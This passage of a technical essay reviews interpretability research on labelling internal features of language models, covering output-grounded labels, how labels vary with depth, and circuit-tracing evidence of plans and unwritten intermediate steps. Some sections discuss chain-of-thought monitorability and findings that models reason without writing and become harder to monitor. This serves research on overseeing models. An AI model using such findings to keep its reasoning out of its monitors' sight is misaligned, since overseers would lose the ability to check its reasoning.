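Both designs cause problems for the standard labelling procedure, which records one activation per token and marks the active tokens for the labeller. In a looped model, each token has a separate activation for every loop. If one loop computes 408 and the next computes 417, the features for both numbers have the same activating example, "17 × 24 + 9 =", with the same token marked. Researchers could label each loop separately, but the labeller would still have to work out how far the calculation had got by that loop.

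When a model feeds vectors back into itself instead of writing text, there are no tokens to mark, and thirty steps of reasoning may all follow the same prompt. Each state is still a function of that prompt, but a labeller might have to work through all thirty steps to recognise what a set of prompts has in common at step thirty. Labels might still work if the model reused the features it has for ordinary text, so that the unwritten 408 had the same direction as a written one. However, training does not directly push the model to do this during steps that never become text.

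The available evidence concerns what such models write. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two looped models from the Ouro family on eight tasks and compared how much a monitor could learn from their output at different numbers of loops. The monitor received only the chain of thought in one set of tests and all the messages in another. On most tasks, the amount of written reasoning stayed fairly stable as the number of loops increased.

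The study also tested whether changes in the length of the chain of thought explained changes in monitorability between four loops and eight. Across 32 combinations of task, model and stress test, the correlation was 0.248, which was not statistically significant, though 32 comparisons are too few to rule out a modest relationship. Going from four loops to eight doubles the looped processing behind each token, but the models mostly wrote about as much as before, so the length of a chain of thought is a poor guide to how much a model computes without writing. These tests did not measure whether text-matching labels work on the vectors inside the loops.

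### Whether the computation is mostly unwritten

Two recent sets of results show that models are getting better at reasoning without writing out the steps. This bears on premise 2, the claim about how much of the computation is about the model's own reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their release and published its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), by the technology desk of the Chinese news site iFeng, gives the figures for one of the tests. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI tested earlier was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are, not how long the models took.

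This is good evidence that intermediate states matter. A problem that takes a strong student 40 minutes normally has many steps, so a model that answers it without writing out any steps must either do something equivalent internally or find a shortcut. For example, a model trained on a close variant of the problem may rely on memory and need far fewer steps than the student, so the result is stronger evidence when the problem is new to the model.

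Wang and colleagues, whose OpenAI study linked better text prediction to better unwritten reasoning, found the same link for some changes of architecture. They also measured how far models can control what their chains of thought contain. Their measure of text prediction is the perplexity of the base model, which is the model before developers train it further. Lower is better, and for a text of $N$ tokens the perplexity is

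$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\right),$$

so a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models had a different effect: they could increase control over the chain of thought.

draganover collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and reasoning without a chain of thought, and argues that developers should publish the relationship for their own models. If it holds, unwritten reasoning will improve as a by-product of making base models better, even if no developer aims for it. But a better base model is better at most things, including reasoning in writing. The correlation doesn't show that the balance is shifting from written to unwritten reasoning.

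AISI's and OpenAI's results both concern what a model can do when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning. Neither measures a share of total computation, and a model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning when it has the choice. Wang and colleagues also describe their two measures as imperfect proxies for monitorability, which is different from both the ability to answer without writing and a share of computation.

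A more basic difficulty is that nobody has settled how to measure the share of computation that is unwritten. Counting operations gives odd results. Leaving aside the prompt, a model with 40 layers that writes a 500-token solution runs 500 passes, or 20,000 layer computations. If it gives a one-token answer instead, it runs 40. The short answer therefore involves far less internal computation in total, even though none of the working is written out. In both cases nearly all the operations are internal, because a written token is only the final product of a pass. By this count, computation was already "mostly unwritten" in the earliest language models, whose internal work may have been largely grammar and word association.

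A more useful measure would be how much of the computation that contributes to the reasoning appears in the text. Coverage comes close to this but can mislead, because a chain of thought may contain every step a reader needs even if the model settled on the answer before writing the first one. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* therefore separates coverage from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the reasoning the model actually used. To measure faithfulness in full, researchers would have to identify what the internal states represent and do. They can't assume that text-matching labels are good enough for this, because the reliability of those labels is in question. *Verbalizable Representations* measures a share of internal activity, but only the share that holds concepts the model can report.

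The claim that models compute mostly about their own reasoning is therefore unproven, and it isn't clear what would prove it. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that capable models do a substantial amount of reasoning they don't write down, and that the amount they can do has grown quickly. That is enough to make the labels a problem for some purposes. For example, someone who wants to know whether a model has a concealed plan needs the right labels on a handful of features, whatever fraction of the computation those features make up.

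## Labels made from a feature's effects, and how labels change with layer depth

The labelling model labelled EleutherAI's pronoun feature correctly only after it was given the words the feature promoted. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether this kind of evidence helps in general. They compared the usual input-grounded labels, which describe the text that activates a feature, with output-grounded labels, which describe what the feature makes the model more or less likely to write.

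One example feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Either description alone would mislead a reader, but together they suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

### Projecting a feature onto the vocabulary

The cheaper of the two output-grounded methods needs no text at all. It uses the matrix that produces the model's final token scores, usually written $W_U$. Each token has its own row in $W_U$, and its score is the dot product of that row with the vector. The matrix accepts any vector of the right length, so researchers can also apply it to a vector from an earlier layer $\ell$:

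$$\text{scores}_t^{\ell} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_t^{\ell})$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model does just before its final step. This technique is called the logit lens because a token's raw score is called its "logit". It gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped every layer after $\ell$. On the Dallas prompt, a researcher might look for "Texas" among the highest-scoring tokens halfway through the model.

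Vocabulary projection, or VocabProj, applies the same step to the direction of a single feature, $v_f$:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

The result is one number per token, high for tokens that the feature should promote and low for tokens that it should suppress. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens to GPT-4o mini and asked it for a label.

This shortcut relies on a direction meaning the same thing in the middle of the model as it does at the end. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens is unreliable, partly because models may represent the same feature differently at different layers. The lens didn't produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models. The tuned lens corrects for differences between layers with a small transformation learned for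 each one. VocabProj has no such correction, and it also leaves out whatever the later layers do with the feature. If a feature holds a partial result that a later layer will add to something else, the projection may be a poor guide to the feature's real effect.

### Amplifying a feature and watching the scores

The second method, TokenChange, includes the later layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, recorded the score of every token in the vocabulary at every position, then fixed the feature at a high value $m$ and ran the prompts again. For each token $y$ they calculated the average change:

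$$\delta(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p,t}\Big[s_{p,t}(y \mid a_f \leftarrow m) - s_{p,t}(y)\Big]$$

Here $s_{p,t}(y)$ is the score of token $y$ at position $t$ of prompt $p$, and $N = 1{,}024$ is the number of positions. The labelling model then received the 20 tokens whose scores rose most and the 20 whose scores fell most.

TokenChange gives causal evidence because it edits the model and measures what happens, while VocabProj relies on the geometry of the vectors. But TokenChange averages over 32 random passages, which hides effects that occur only in particular contexts. A feature that holds the product 408 may matter a great deal when the model is about to add 9 to it, and random passages are unlikely to include such a moment.

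VocabProj and TokenChange take far less compute than collecting activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that, for all the MLP features in Gemma 2 2B, collecting examples from a sample of 25,000 passages takes about $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ operations. VocabProj takes about 140 times fewer, and TokenChange about 390 times fewer.

### How the labels scored

The comparison covered about 12,000 features. Most came from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and the rest were MLP neurons from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Each label was tested in two ways. A label passed the input test if sentences based on it activated the feature more, on average, than neutral sentences did.

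In the output test, the researchers fixed the feature at each of four artificial values, two positive and two negative, chosen to shift the model's next-token predictions by a set amount. At each value, the model continued three short openings, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens, giving 12 texts in total. The researchers made two more sets of 12, each by steering a random feature, and a judge model had to pick the set that matched the label. For one feature, labelled as urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions, the steered texts included a warning about a contagious new epidemic and a complaint about worms invading a barn.

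Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The judge model did better than three graduate students who tried the same task on 100 features.

The table gives the percentage of labels that passed each test, with the input test first. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 1 to 3 points on either side.

| Evidence behind the label | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | Gemma 2 2B, MLP | Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
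|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| One label from all the evidence | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| The three labels joined together | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

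Labels generally did best on the test that matched how they were made. On the input test, labels from activating examples beat both output-based methods, VocabProj and TokenChange, in every column. The output-based methods' advantage on the output test is less clear than the paper suggests. For the residual-stream features of Llama 3.1 8B, labels from activating examples tied with TokenChange and beat VocabProj by more than seven points. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, the three methods were within about a point of one another.

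Guessing inflates the output scores. Suppose the judge recognises the right set for a share $k$ of the labels and guesses on the rest. Its success rate is then $p = k + (1-k)/3$, which gives

$$k = \frac{3p - 1}{2}.$$

On this estimate, labels from activating examples helped the judge identify what a feature did for 24% of Gemma's residual-stream features but only 3% of its MLP features. Combining all three labels raised the residual-stream figure to 50%. Output-grounded labels were not much better for MLP features, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that these features may be harder to steer because each MLP changes the residual stream only gradually.

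The input scores in different columns aren't comparable either. An SAE feature is usually inactive, and if its activation is zero on all ten sentences, the averages tie and the label fails. A neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, so even a useless label would pass about half the time. This probably explains some of the gap between 85.6% for neurons and 30.3% for Llama's SAE features.

Combining the evidence gave the best results for Gemma on both tests. It helped less for the Llama neurons, where VocabProj alone did about as well as any combination on the output test. Surprisingly, evidence about Gemma's outputs raised the *input* scores in the residual stream by ten points. That evidence may have helped the labelling model identify what the feature responds to. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that a longer label gives the sentence writer more chances to use a word that activates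 the feature, which would raise the score even if the label were no more accurate.

### How often the two kinds of label agree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared labels that had passed the tests by hand for 100 of Gemma's SAE features, half from MLPs and half from the residual stream. The labels from activating text and from VocabProj were similar for 41 features. For example, both methods connected one feature with horror, drama and other kinds of storytelling.

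In another 23 pairs, the labels were complementary. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog version of the paper, describes a feature that is most active on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral" and promotes "week", "day" and "year". Both labels are correct, and a reader who has both can see that the feature helps to produce phrases such as "election year". In 23 more pairs, the output label was a more abstract version of the input label. The last 13 pairs had no clear relation. For example, one feature was active on notable places and organisations, but its projected tokens concerned self-reflection and purpose.

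A second estimate comes from the dual-end agent of Liu and colleagues, which writes one label for what activates a feature, one for what the feature promotes, and a third for how the two are connected. Among 215 features with good labels on both sides, the concept was the same on both sides in only 29% of cases. In 64%, the concepts were different but related. For instance, a feature active on "tourism" promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. In the other 7%, the evidence supported no connection. For example, a feature active on "progress" promoted British forms such as "whilst".

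The two studies set different boundaries between "similar" and "related", and the distinction is hard to make. Two researchers who independently classified 40 of Liu's features agreed on 70% of them. Still, in both samples, input labels alone would have missed something about the effects of more than half the features.

### Features that no text had activated

Output-grounded methods can also label features that have no activating examples. Researchers call a feature "dead" if it never activates on their text collection. In some SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, as many as 29% of features were dead.

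Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features and used VocabProj and TokenChange to guess what would activate them. For each feature, a language model wrote 150 sentences from the output labels. The researchers also assembled 1,450 sequences from the tokens the two methods picked out. In the residual stream, 62% of the features activated on at least one of these prompts, compared with 9.1% in the MLPs. One revived feature had a VocabProj label about gaming, and the prompt that activated it was about player choices and branching stories. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model wrote about game updates, game balance and a night out bowling.

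The 62% figure is good evidence that many "dead" features look dead only because the text collection doesn't activate them. It is harder to judge how much the output labels contributed to that result without a matching run on random tokens. In 73% of the successful cases, the prompt was a single token after the marker that opens a text, an odd input that may activate a feature for reasons unrelated to its label. A projection also produces top tokens for any direction, even a meaningless one, so a dead feature that no prompt activates may still get a plausible label.

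Short prompts will also miss features that need context. The agent built by Liu and colleagues can test all 255,994 ordinary tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, one at a time. None of them activated one feature in layer 18. When the agent put "Despite" before each token, 39 tokens activated it, including "flawless" and "manageable". A feature that depends on several steps of reasoning would need a much longer context, and neither method offers a way to find it.

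### Whether labels get worse with depth

The first layers mostly represent the words in the model's input. If plans and partial results build up in later layers, and matching text can't identify them, then input-grounded labels should get steadily worse from the first layer to the last.

The earliest evidence fitted this prediction. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its neuron labels worked poorly for larger models, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain". Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the same work, describes scores falling with depth. But these results are about neurons, and if deeper neurons mix more concepts, their labels will score worse even when each concept is easy to name. SAEs are designed to separate such mixtures, so the prediction also needs to be tested on SAE features.

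He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a model to write labels directly from a feature's direction. They started with the instruction-tuned version of the model whose features they wanted to label. Its prompt asks for a description of an internal feature and contains a placeholder token. At that token, after the second layer, they add the feature's direction $v$ to the residual-stream vector $h$, scaled to the same length:

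$$h' = h + \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}\, v$$

The labelling model first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes six candidate labels for each new feature, and another model writes four texts from each candidate. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of those four texts. Two rounds of training favor the highest-scoring candidates over plausible ones that score lower.

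He and colleagues tested the labels on Gemma 2 9B at depths of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, using the input and output tests from Gur-Arieh's paper. They also measured how often sentences written from a label activated the feature strongly. All three scores were highest at 30% depth and dipped at 50% depth, where labels scored 77.3% on the input test and 71.0% on the output test. From 70% to 90% depth, the input score recovered and stayed above 80%, while the output score fell to its lowest point. Four smaller training runs at 70% depth averaged 77.5% on the input test and 69.0% on the output test, so the exact scores depend somewhat on the setup.

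The same study scored Neuronpedia's default labels, which come from activating examples alone, at two layers in each of three models. These scores are the most direct test of the usual method. Each score is the percentage of 300 features whose labels passed, and the input test's score is listed first.

| Model and layer | Approximate depth | Neuronpedia's default labels | SAEExplainer's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
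| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 50% | 62.7 / 62.7 | 77.3 / 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 75% | 70.3 / 57.3 | 84.3 / 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 50% | 49.0 / 69.3 | 68.0 / 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 80% | 56.0 / 69.0 | 77.7 / 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 20% | 67.3 / 64.0 | 82.7 / 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 50% | 38.3 / 33.0 | 51.0 / 38.3 |

With 300 features per layer, a gap between two layers is unlikely to be chance only if it is about eight points or more. The rises in the two smaller models are around that size. The drop in Gemma 2 27B is far larger, and at layer 22 the output score for Neuronpedia's labels is no better than guessing. This drop supports the prediction less strongly than those two layers alone suggest, because He and colleagues also tested SAEExplainer at layer 34 of the same model and describe layer 22 as a dip, like the one in the middle of Gemma 2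 9B. They suspect that larger models differ in how finely their features divide up concepts, but leave the cause open.

### Before and after an agent revises the labels

Liu and colleagues tested the dual-end agent on 250 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. For the output side, the agent amplifies a feature where the feature is already active, by default at the token with the highest activation. It keeps the 30 tokens whose scores rise most, $T^+$, and the 30 whose scores fall most, $T^-$. A judge marks each token $v$ with $a_v = 1$ if the label covers it and $a_v = 0$ if not. If $\Delta(v)$ is the change in the token's score, the label's output score is

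$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{v \in T^+} a_v\,\Delta(v) \;-\; \sum_{v \in T^-} a_v\,|\Delta(v)|}{\sum_{v \in T^+} \Delta(v)}.$$

Suppose amplifying a feature for cats raises "cute" by 4, "lovely" by 3 and "purr" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 2. The label "affectionate words" covers 7 of the 8 points of increase and scores 0.88. "Words about animals" covers all 8, but it also covers "fierce", which subtracts 2 points, so it scores 0.75. This penalty lowers the scores of labels broad enough to cover everything.

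The agent writes labels, then revises them for up to ten rounds. The input scores below combine the average coverage and boundary rejection that Liu and colleagues report for each layer.

| Layer | Input score, first labels | Input score, revised | Output score, first labels | Output score, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
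| 18 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| 24 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

In these studies, the input scores of the first labels come closest to showing the predicted decline. But nearly all of the drop happens between layer 0 and layer 6, and the remaining three-quarters of the model accounts for only about two points. The drop comes mainly from boundary rejection, which fell from 0.94 at layer 0 to 0.74 at layer 24, meaning that the first labels for deeper features were too broad. Revision fixed most of this, and the final input score at layer 24 was almost as high as at layer 0.

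On the output side, the first labels scored twice as high at layer 24 as at layer 0. After revision, the two layers scored almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68. Some of this improvement was built into the method, because the agent sees which tokens a feature promotes, writes a label for them, and revises it using a score for how well it covers those same tokens. A second judge model made the same pass-or-fail decision 87% of the time, which suggests the judge is reliable but doesn't address the circularity.

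### Where the depth results disagree

The results conflict most clearly in late layers. The output scores from He and colleagues were lowest at 90% depth, while those for the first labels from Liu and colleagues were highest at about the same depth. Liu's team also ran TokenChange on 100 features for comparison, and its score rose from 0.11 at layer 0 to 0.46 at layer 24.

Differences between the tests could explain this. SAEExplainer's final training rewards labels only for activating the feature, and its output test measures whether a judge can recognise the feature's influence in open-ended text. Liu's agent works from a list of the tokens that the feature promotes, and its test measures how much of that list the label covers. A late feature that pushes the model towards one or two specific next words would have a short, tidy list, but might have little noticeable effect on the 25 tokens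 that follow "I think". The studies also used models of different sizes, so settling the matter would require running both tests on the same features.

The best layer for input labels also differed between the models. It was layer 0 in Gemma 2 2B and 30% of the way through Gemma 2 9B, where nobody tested the first layer. Liu and colleagues also ran their agent on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, without carrying over any lessons from the Gemma features. The input score, calculated from the coverage and boundary figures, was 0.82 at layer 0, with a low of 0.66 at layer 7 and a high of 0.85 at layer 27, the last layer. These scores are rough because each of these layers had only 20 features.

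None of these patterns is a steady decline, probably because the last layers have to predict the next token, so many of their features are again closely tied to particular words. The features that are hard to label would then be in the middle layers, which are further from the input words but not yet close to the output words. That would fit the dips at 50% depth in both of the larger Gemma models, though not the flat scores across the middle of Gemma 2 2B.

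Averages like these can rule out that depth alone ruins the labels. They are much weaker evidence about premise 3, the claim that activating texts share nothing that reveals a state, because the samples were random features from models that were not solving hard problems. If one feature in fifty tracked a plan or the progress of a proof, and every one of those labels were wrong, the average would fall by at most two points, too little to notice.

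### A good input score with a poor account of function

The neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are the clearest case where labels fit the activating text but describe effects poorly. Labels made from activating examples passed the input test 85.6% of the time and the output test 36.9% of the time, only a few points above chance. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also generated several candidate labels per neuron and kept the one that best predicted its activations, which raised the input score to 89.8% and the output score to 39%. VocabProj scored 45.8% on the output test for the same neurons, though single neurons may have effects too weak for any label to do well.

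Training a labelling model more heavily on activations can make its labels worse at describing a feature's effects. When He and colleagues let SAEExplainer choose from ten candidate labels instead of two, sentences written from its labels activated the features more reliably, but the output score fell. They think choosing for the highest activation favors labels about specific trigger words and loses the feature's broader meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that an earlier study by Paulo's team found a negative correlation between several input scores and a score based on intervening in the model.

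So a flat or rising input score in late layers doesn't mean the usual method explains those layers well. In the terms used for the "Wait" feature, the input test checks only whether a label describes content, and a label can do that correctly at every depth while missing the feature's role. Liu and colleagues similarly note that layer 0 had the best input labels, but the connection between what activated a feature and what it promoted was clearest at layer 24, where a judge rated it 4.28 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.94 at layer 0.

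### The limits of output-grounded labels

Output-grounded labels seem to suit plans and partial results because they describe what a state does. Their main weakness is that both methods describe every feature as a list of vocabulary tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect trouble with features that words don't express naturally, such as those that track a position in the text. A feature that tracks progress through a task has the same problem. If it promotes "finally" and "therefore" near the end, its label will probably be "concluding words", which is no better than the "closing phrases" label that matching text would produce. A feature that only passes a number to a later calculation may not promote any particular word.

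The methods are also weak in early layers, where a feature must pass through many more layers before it affects the output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* describes a prompt on which the logit lens, applied to the largest GPT-Neo model, gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of 32. Liu and colleagues found that projections in shallow layers often just repeat the tokens that activated the feature. A label based on such a projection restates the input, even though it looks like evidence about the output. Projections did not reliably match the effect of steering in the middle layers either.

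Steering is noisy even where it works. A feature's effect is hard to see if researchers amplify it too little, and the text becomes incoherent if they amplify it too much. At a higher setting, a feature for buying things made Llama or Gemma repeat "purchase", which reveals the topic but not how the feature behaves at its normal strength. The labels also depend on the wording of the labelling model's prompt.

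Finally, Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not separate the concepts that a feature promotes from those it suppresses. The difference may not matter much for a label such as "storytelling". But for a feature connected with "Wait" and "Hmm", it determines whether the feature makes a reasoning model stop and check its answer or carry on without checking.

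## Plans and intermediate steps found by circuit tracing

Circuit tracing describes what a feature does on one prompt, whereas activating examples and promoted tokens describe what it does in general. It produces an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced each other and the output when the model chose a particular token. Researchers have used these graphs to find plans and intermediate results inside models, while still naming most of the features from matching text. The graphs are therefore a good test of premise 3, the claim that the activating texts share nothing that reveals such states.

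### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method that the same Anthropic team used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first train a transcoder to stand in for the model's MLPs. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The stand-in for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

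$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$, and the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ turns them into a contribution to layer $\ell$.

With every MLP in a small 18-layer model replaced, the stand-in's most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts, although the test left out the easiest predictions. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add error terms that make up the difference exactly. Nobody can interpret these terms, and the graph does not show what produced them.

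The researchers then freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws on the others, at the values from the model's real run. They do the same with the scaling factors in the normalization steps. The direct effect of one feature on another is now a simple product. If the source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, its effect on the target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

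where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between them. For example, a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature contributes 2 to it. The "Texas" feature activates if all such contributions together exceed its threshold.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. For example, when Claude produces the opposite of "small", a crucial step seems to work by changing where the model attends, which the graph can't show (Lindsey et al.).

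Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the behavior the graph explains, but hundreds of nodes remain. The researchers group similar features, name the groups, and then suppress or strengthen them in the original model to see whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### Where matching text comes in

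A graph is computed without labels, but a person needs them to read it. Ameisen and colleagues labeled features by hand, using the examples that activate them, the tokens they promote and suppress, and the features they connect to. They sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable. Features that respond to or promote specific words were easiest to label, and the more abstract features in the middle layers took more work.

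In one of the researchers' examples, the 18-layer model completed an invented acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". Three features active on "Digital" respond to that word in different contexts, so "digital" is a correct label for all of them. But the word matters here only because it starts with D. The researchers could see this from the connections in the graph, where all three features promoted the same later features. A label based on matching text would not mention it.

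*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) tested whether automatic labels are good enough for this work. GPT-5 mini labelled each feature from five activating examples and the tokens it most promoted and suppressed, then sorted the features into named groups. It made a group for the unstated state or country on 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one. In two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable feature that GPT-5 mini had failed to group.

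This is strong evidence that text-based labels can identify an intermediate step, but GPT-5 mini was also given the prompt, and a language model can infer Texas from "the capital of the state containing Dallas". It was instructed to take group names from the feature labels, but some of the 97 may still be based partly on the prompt. Suppressing the groups made the right answer less likely, which shows that the groups affect the answer but not that their names are right. The earlier swap of Texas features for California ones, which produced "Sacramento", is better evidence for the names.

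### The rhyme experiment

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have chosen the ending before writing the line, or it could have started with no ending in mind and looked for a rhyme at the last word, as the researchers expected.

The graph for "rabbit" supported the second explanation. Important features were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features on "it" activated features for rhymes with that sound, which activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". These promoted "say rabbit" features just before the last word.

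To test this, the team suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature at one token position at a time. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break. They also made a graph for the word "like", in the middle of the line. In that graph, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led towards "like a starving rabbit". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose wording that led to "habit" instead.

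The team added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the matching word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "gentle light", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the "rabbit" feature added, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In another poem the same feature produced "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

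Together these results are good evidence of a plan, because the features affected both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. But the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the transcoder lacked the right features or because the model was not planning.

### What the label "rabbit" leaves out

The "green" feature came from a different poem, where it represented a planned word. In ordinary text it is active on the word "green" in many contexts, and on misspellings of it. Someone who didn't know about the rhyme experiment would correctly label it "green" from those examples.

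That label describes what the feature represents. The evidence that it serves as a plan is that it is active on a line break, before the word has appeared, and that it connects in the graph to the words that follow.

This kind of reuse is the best reply to premise 3. Later layers can use the plan through their existing connections, and the existing labels still apply to it, even if the text collection contains no plans.

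Hanna and Ameisen relied on this when they searched for planning features in Qwen-3 models. They accepted a feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in five of the ten passages that activated it most. This search found much the same features as a manual one. Strengthening these features fivefold greatly improved the models' performance on prompts where they should have written "an" but had not, while strengthening random features did not help.

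A search like this requires knowing the planned word in advance. Someone looking for an unknown plan would have to notice "rabbit" among the labels of roughly a hundred features active at the line break. Patel and colleagues tried looking for unknown plans. They labelled graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, had a language model pick out ten, and read those, two of which were interesting. In one, the prompt said that a highway "begins to follow the North", and the model predicted "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the prompt did not mention water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The labels indicated a river before the model had mentioned one, but without an intervention it isn't clear that this was a plan, because the river features may only have helped the model predict "Fork".

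### A diagnosis that the prompt does not name

A medical example from Lindsey and colleagues follows the same two-step pattern as the Dallas and Texas example, but its middle step is less obvious. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe abdominal pain, a mild headache, nausea and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude answered "visual disturbances", a sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous pregnancy complication.

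The prompt did not contain the word "preeclampsia", but several features for it were active, including one that is normally most active on the word itself. Features for pregnancy and high blood pressure promoted the preeclampsia features most strongly, and the preeclampsia features promoted features for further symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude asked about decreased appetite instead, which fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. Features for such a disorder had also been active.

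As with "rabbit", ordinary text gives the right label for a state that the model has not written down. But correct labels did not always explain the reasoning. In a similar case about a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the team found features for heart failure and acute coronary syndrome, but could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses when it asked about chest pain.

### Recognising an unfamiliar name

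Claude also has states that concern what it knows. When the team asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it could not find a record of him. The graph showed a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any conversation with a user. Features for unfamiliar names increase their activity further. When the team asked about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Claude replied "Basketball".

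Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin question made Claude name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes produced an answer that suggested uncertainty.

The same features may explain why Claude, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, perhaps because Claude recognized his name without knowing his papers. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. The circuit is incomplete, though. Most interventions needed unusually large changes, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

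The "can't answer" features are easy to name from text because they are active where an assistant says that it lacks information. The unfamiliar-name features are harder to name because a passage that mentions an obscure person does not show whether the model has heard of them. An automatic labeller could easily label these features "people's names". Testing that label on famous names would show that it is wrong, but finding the correct label would require recognizing that the model knows more about some of the people than others.

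### Where reuse stops helping

The argument from reused features works best when a state represents something that people write about, such as an animal, a place or a disease, and is weaker for calculations. Claude adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. One feature on the second path is active when Claude adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

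In ordinary text, that feature is active in astronomical tables, a table of business costs and academic citations. In one citation, to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model was about to write the year 1995. The journal first appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number. A labeller shown a few such citations would probably label the feature "journal volume numbers". Lindsey and colleagues recognized the feature because they had also plotted its activity on 10,000 addition problems. When they replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

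A labeller has to do the sums to see what these texts share, as with the unwritten 408. Patel and colleagues found that their automatic labels for arithmetic were too coarse to capture the known steps.

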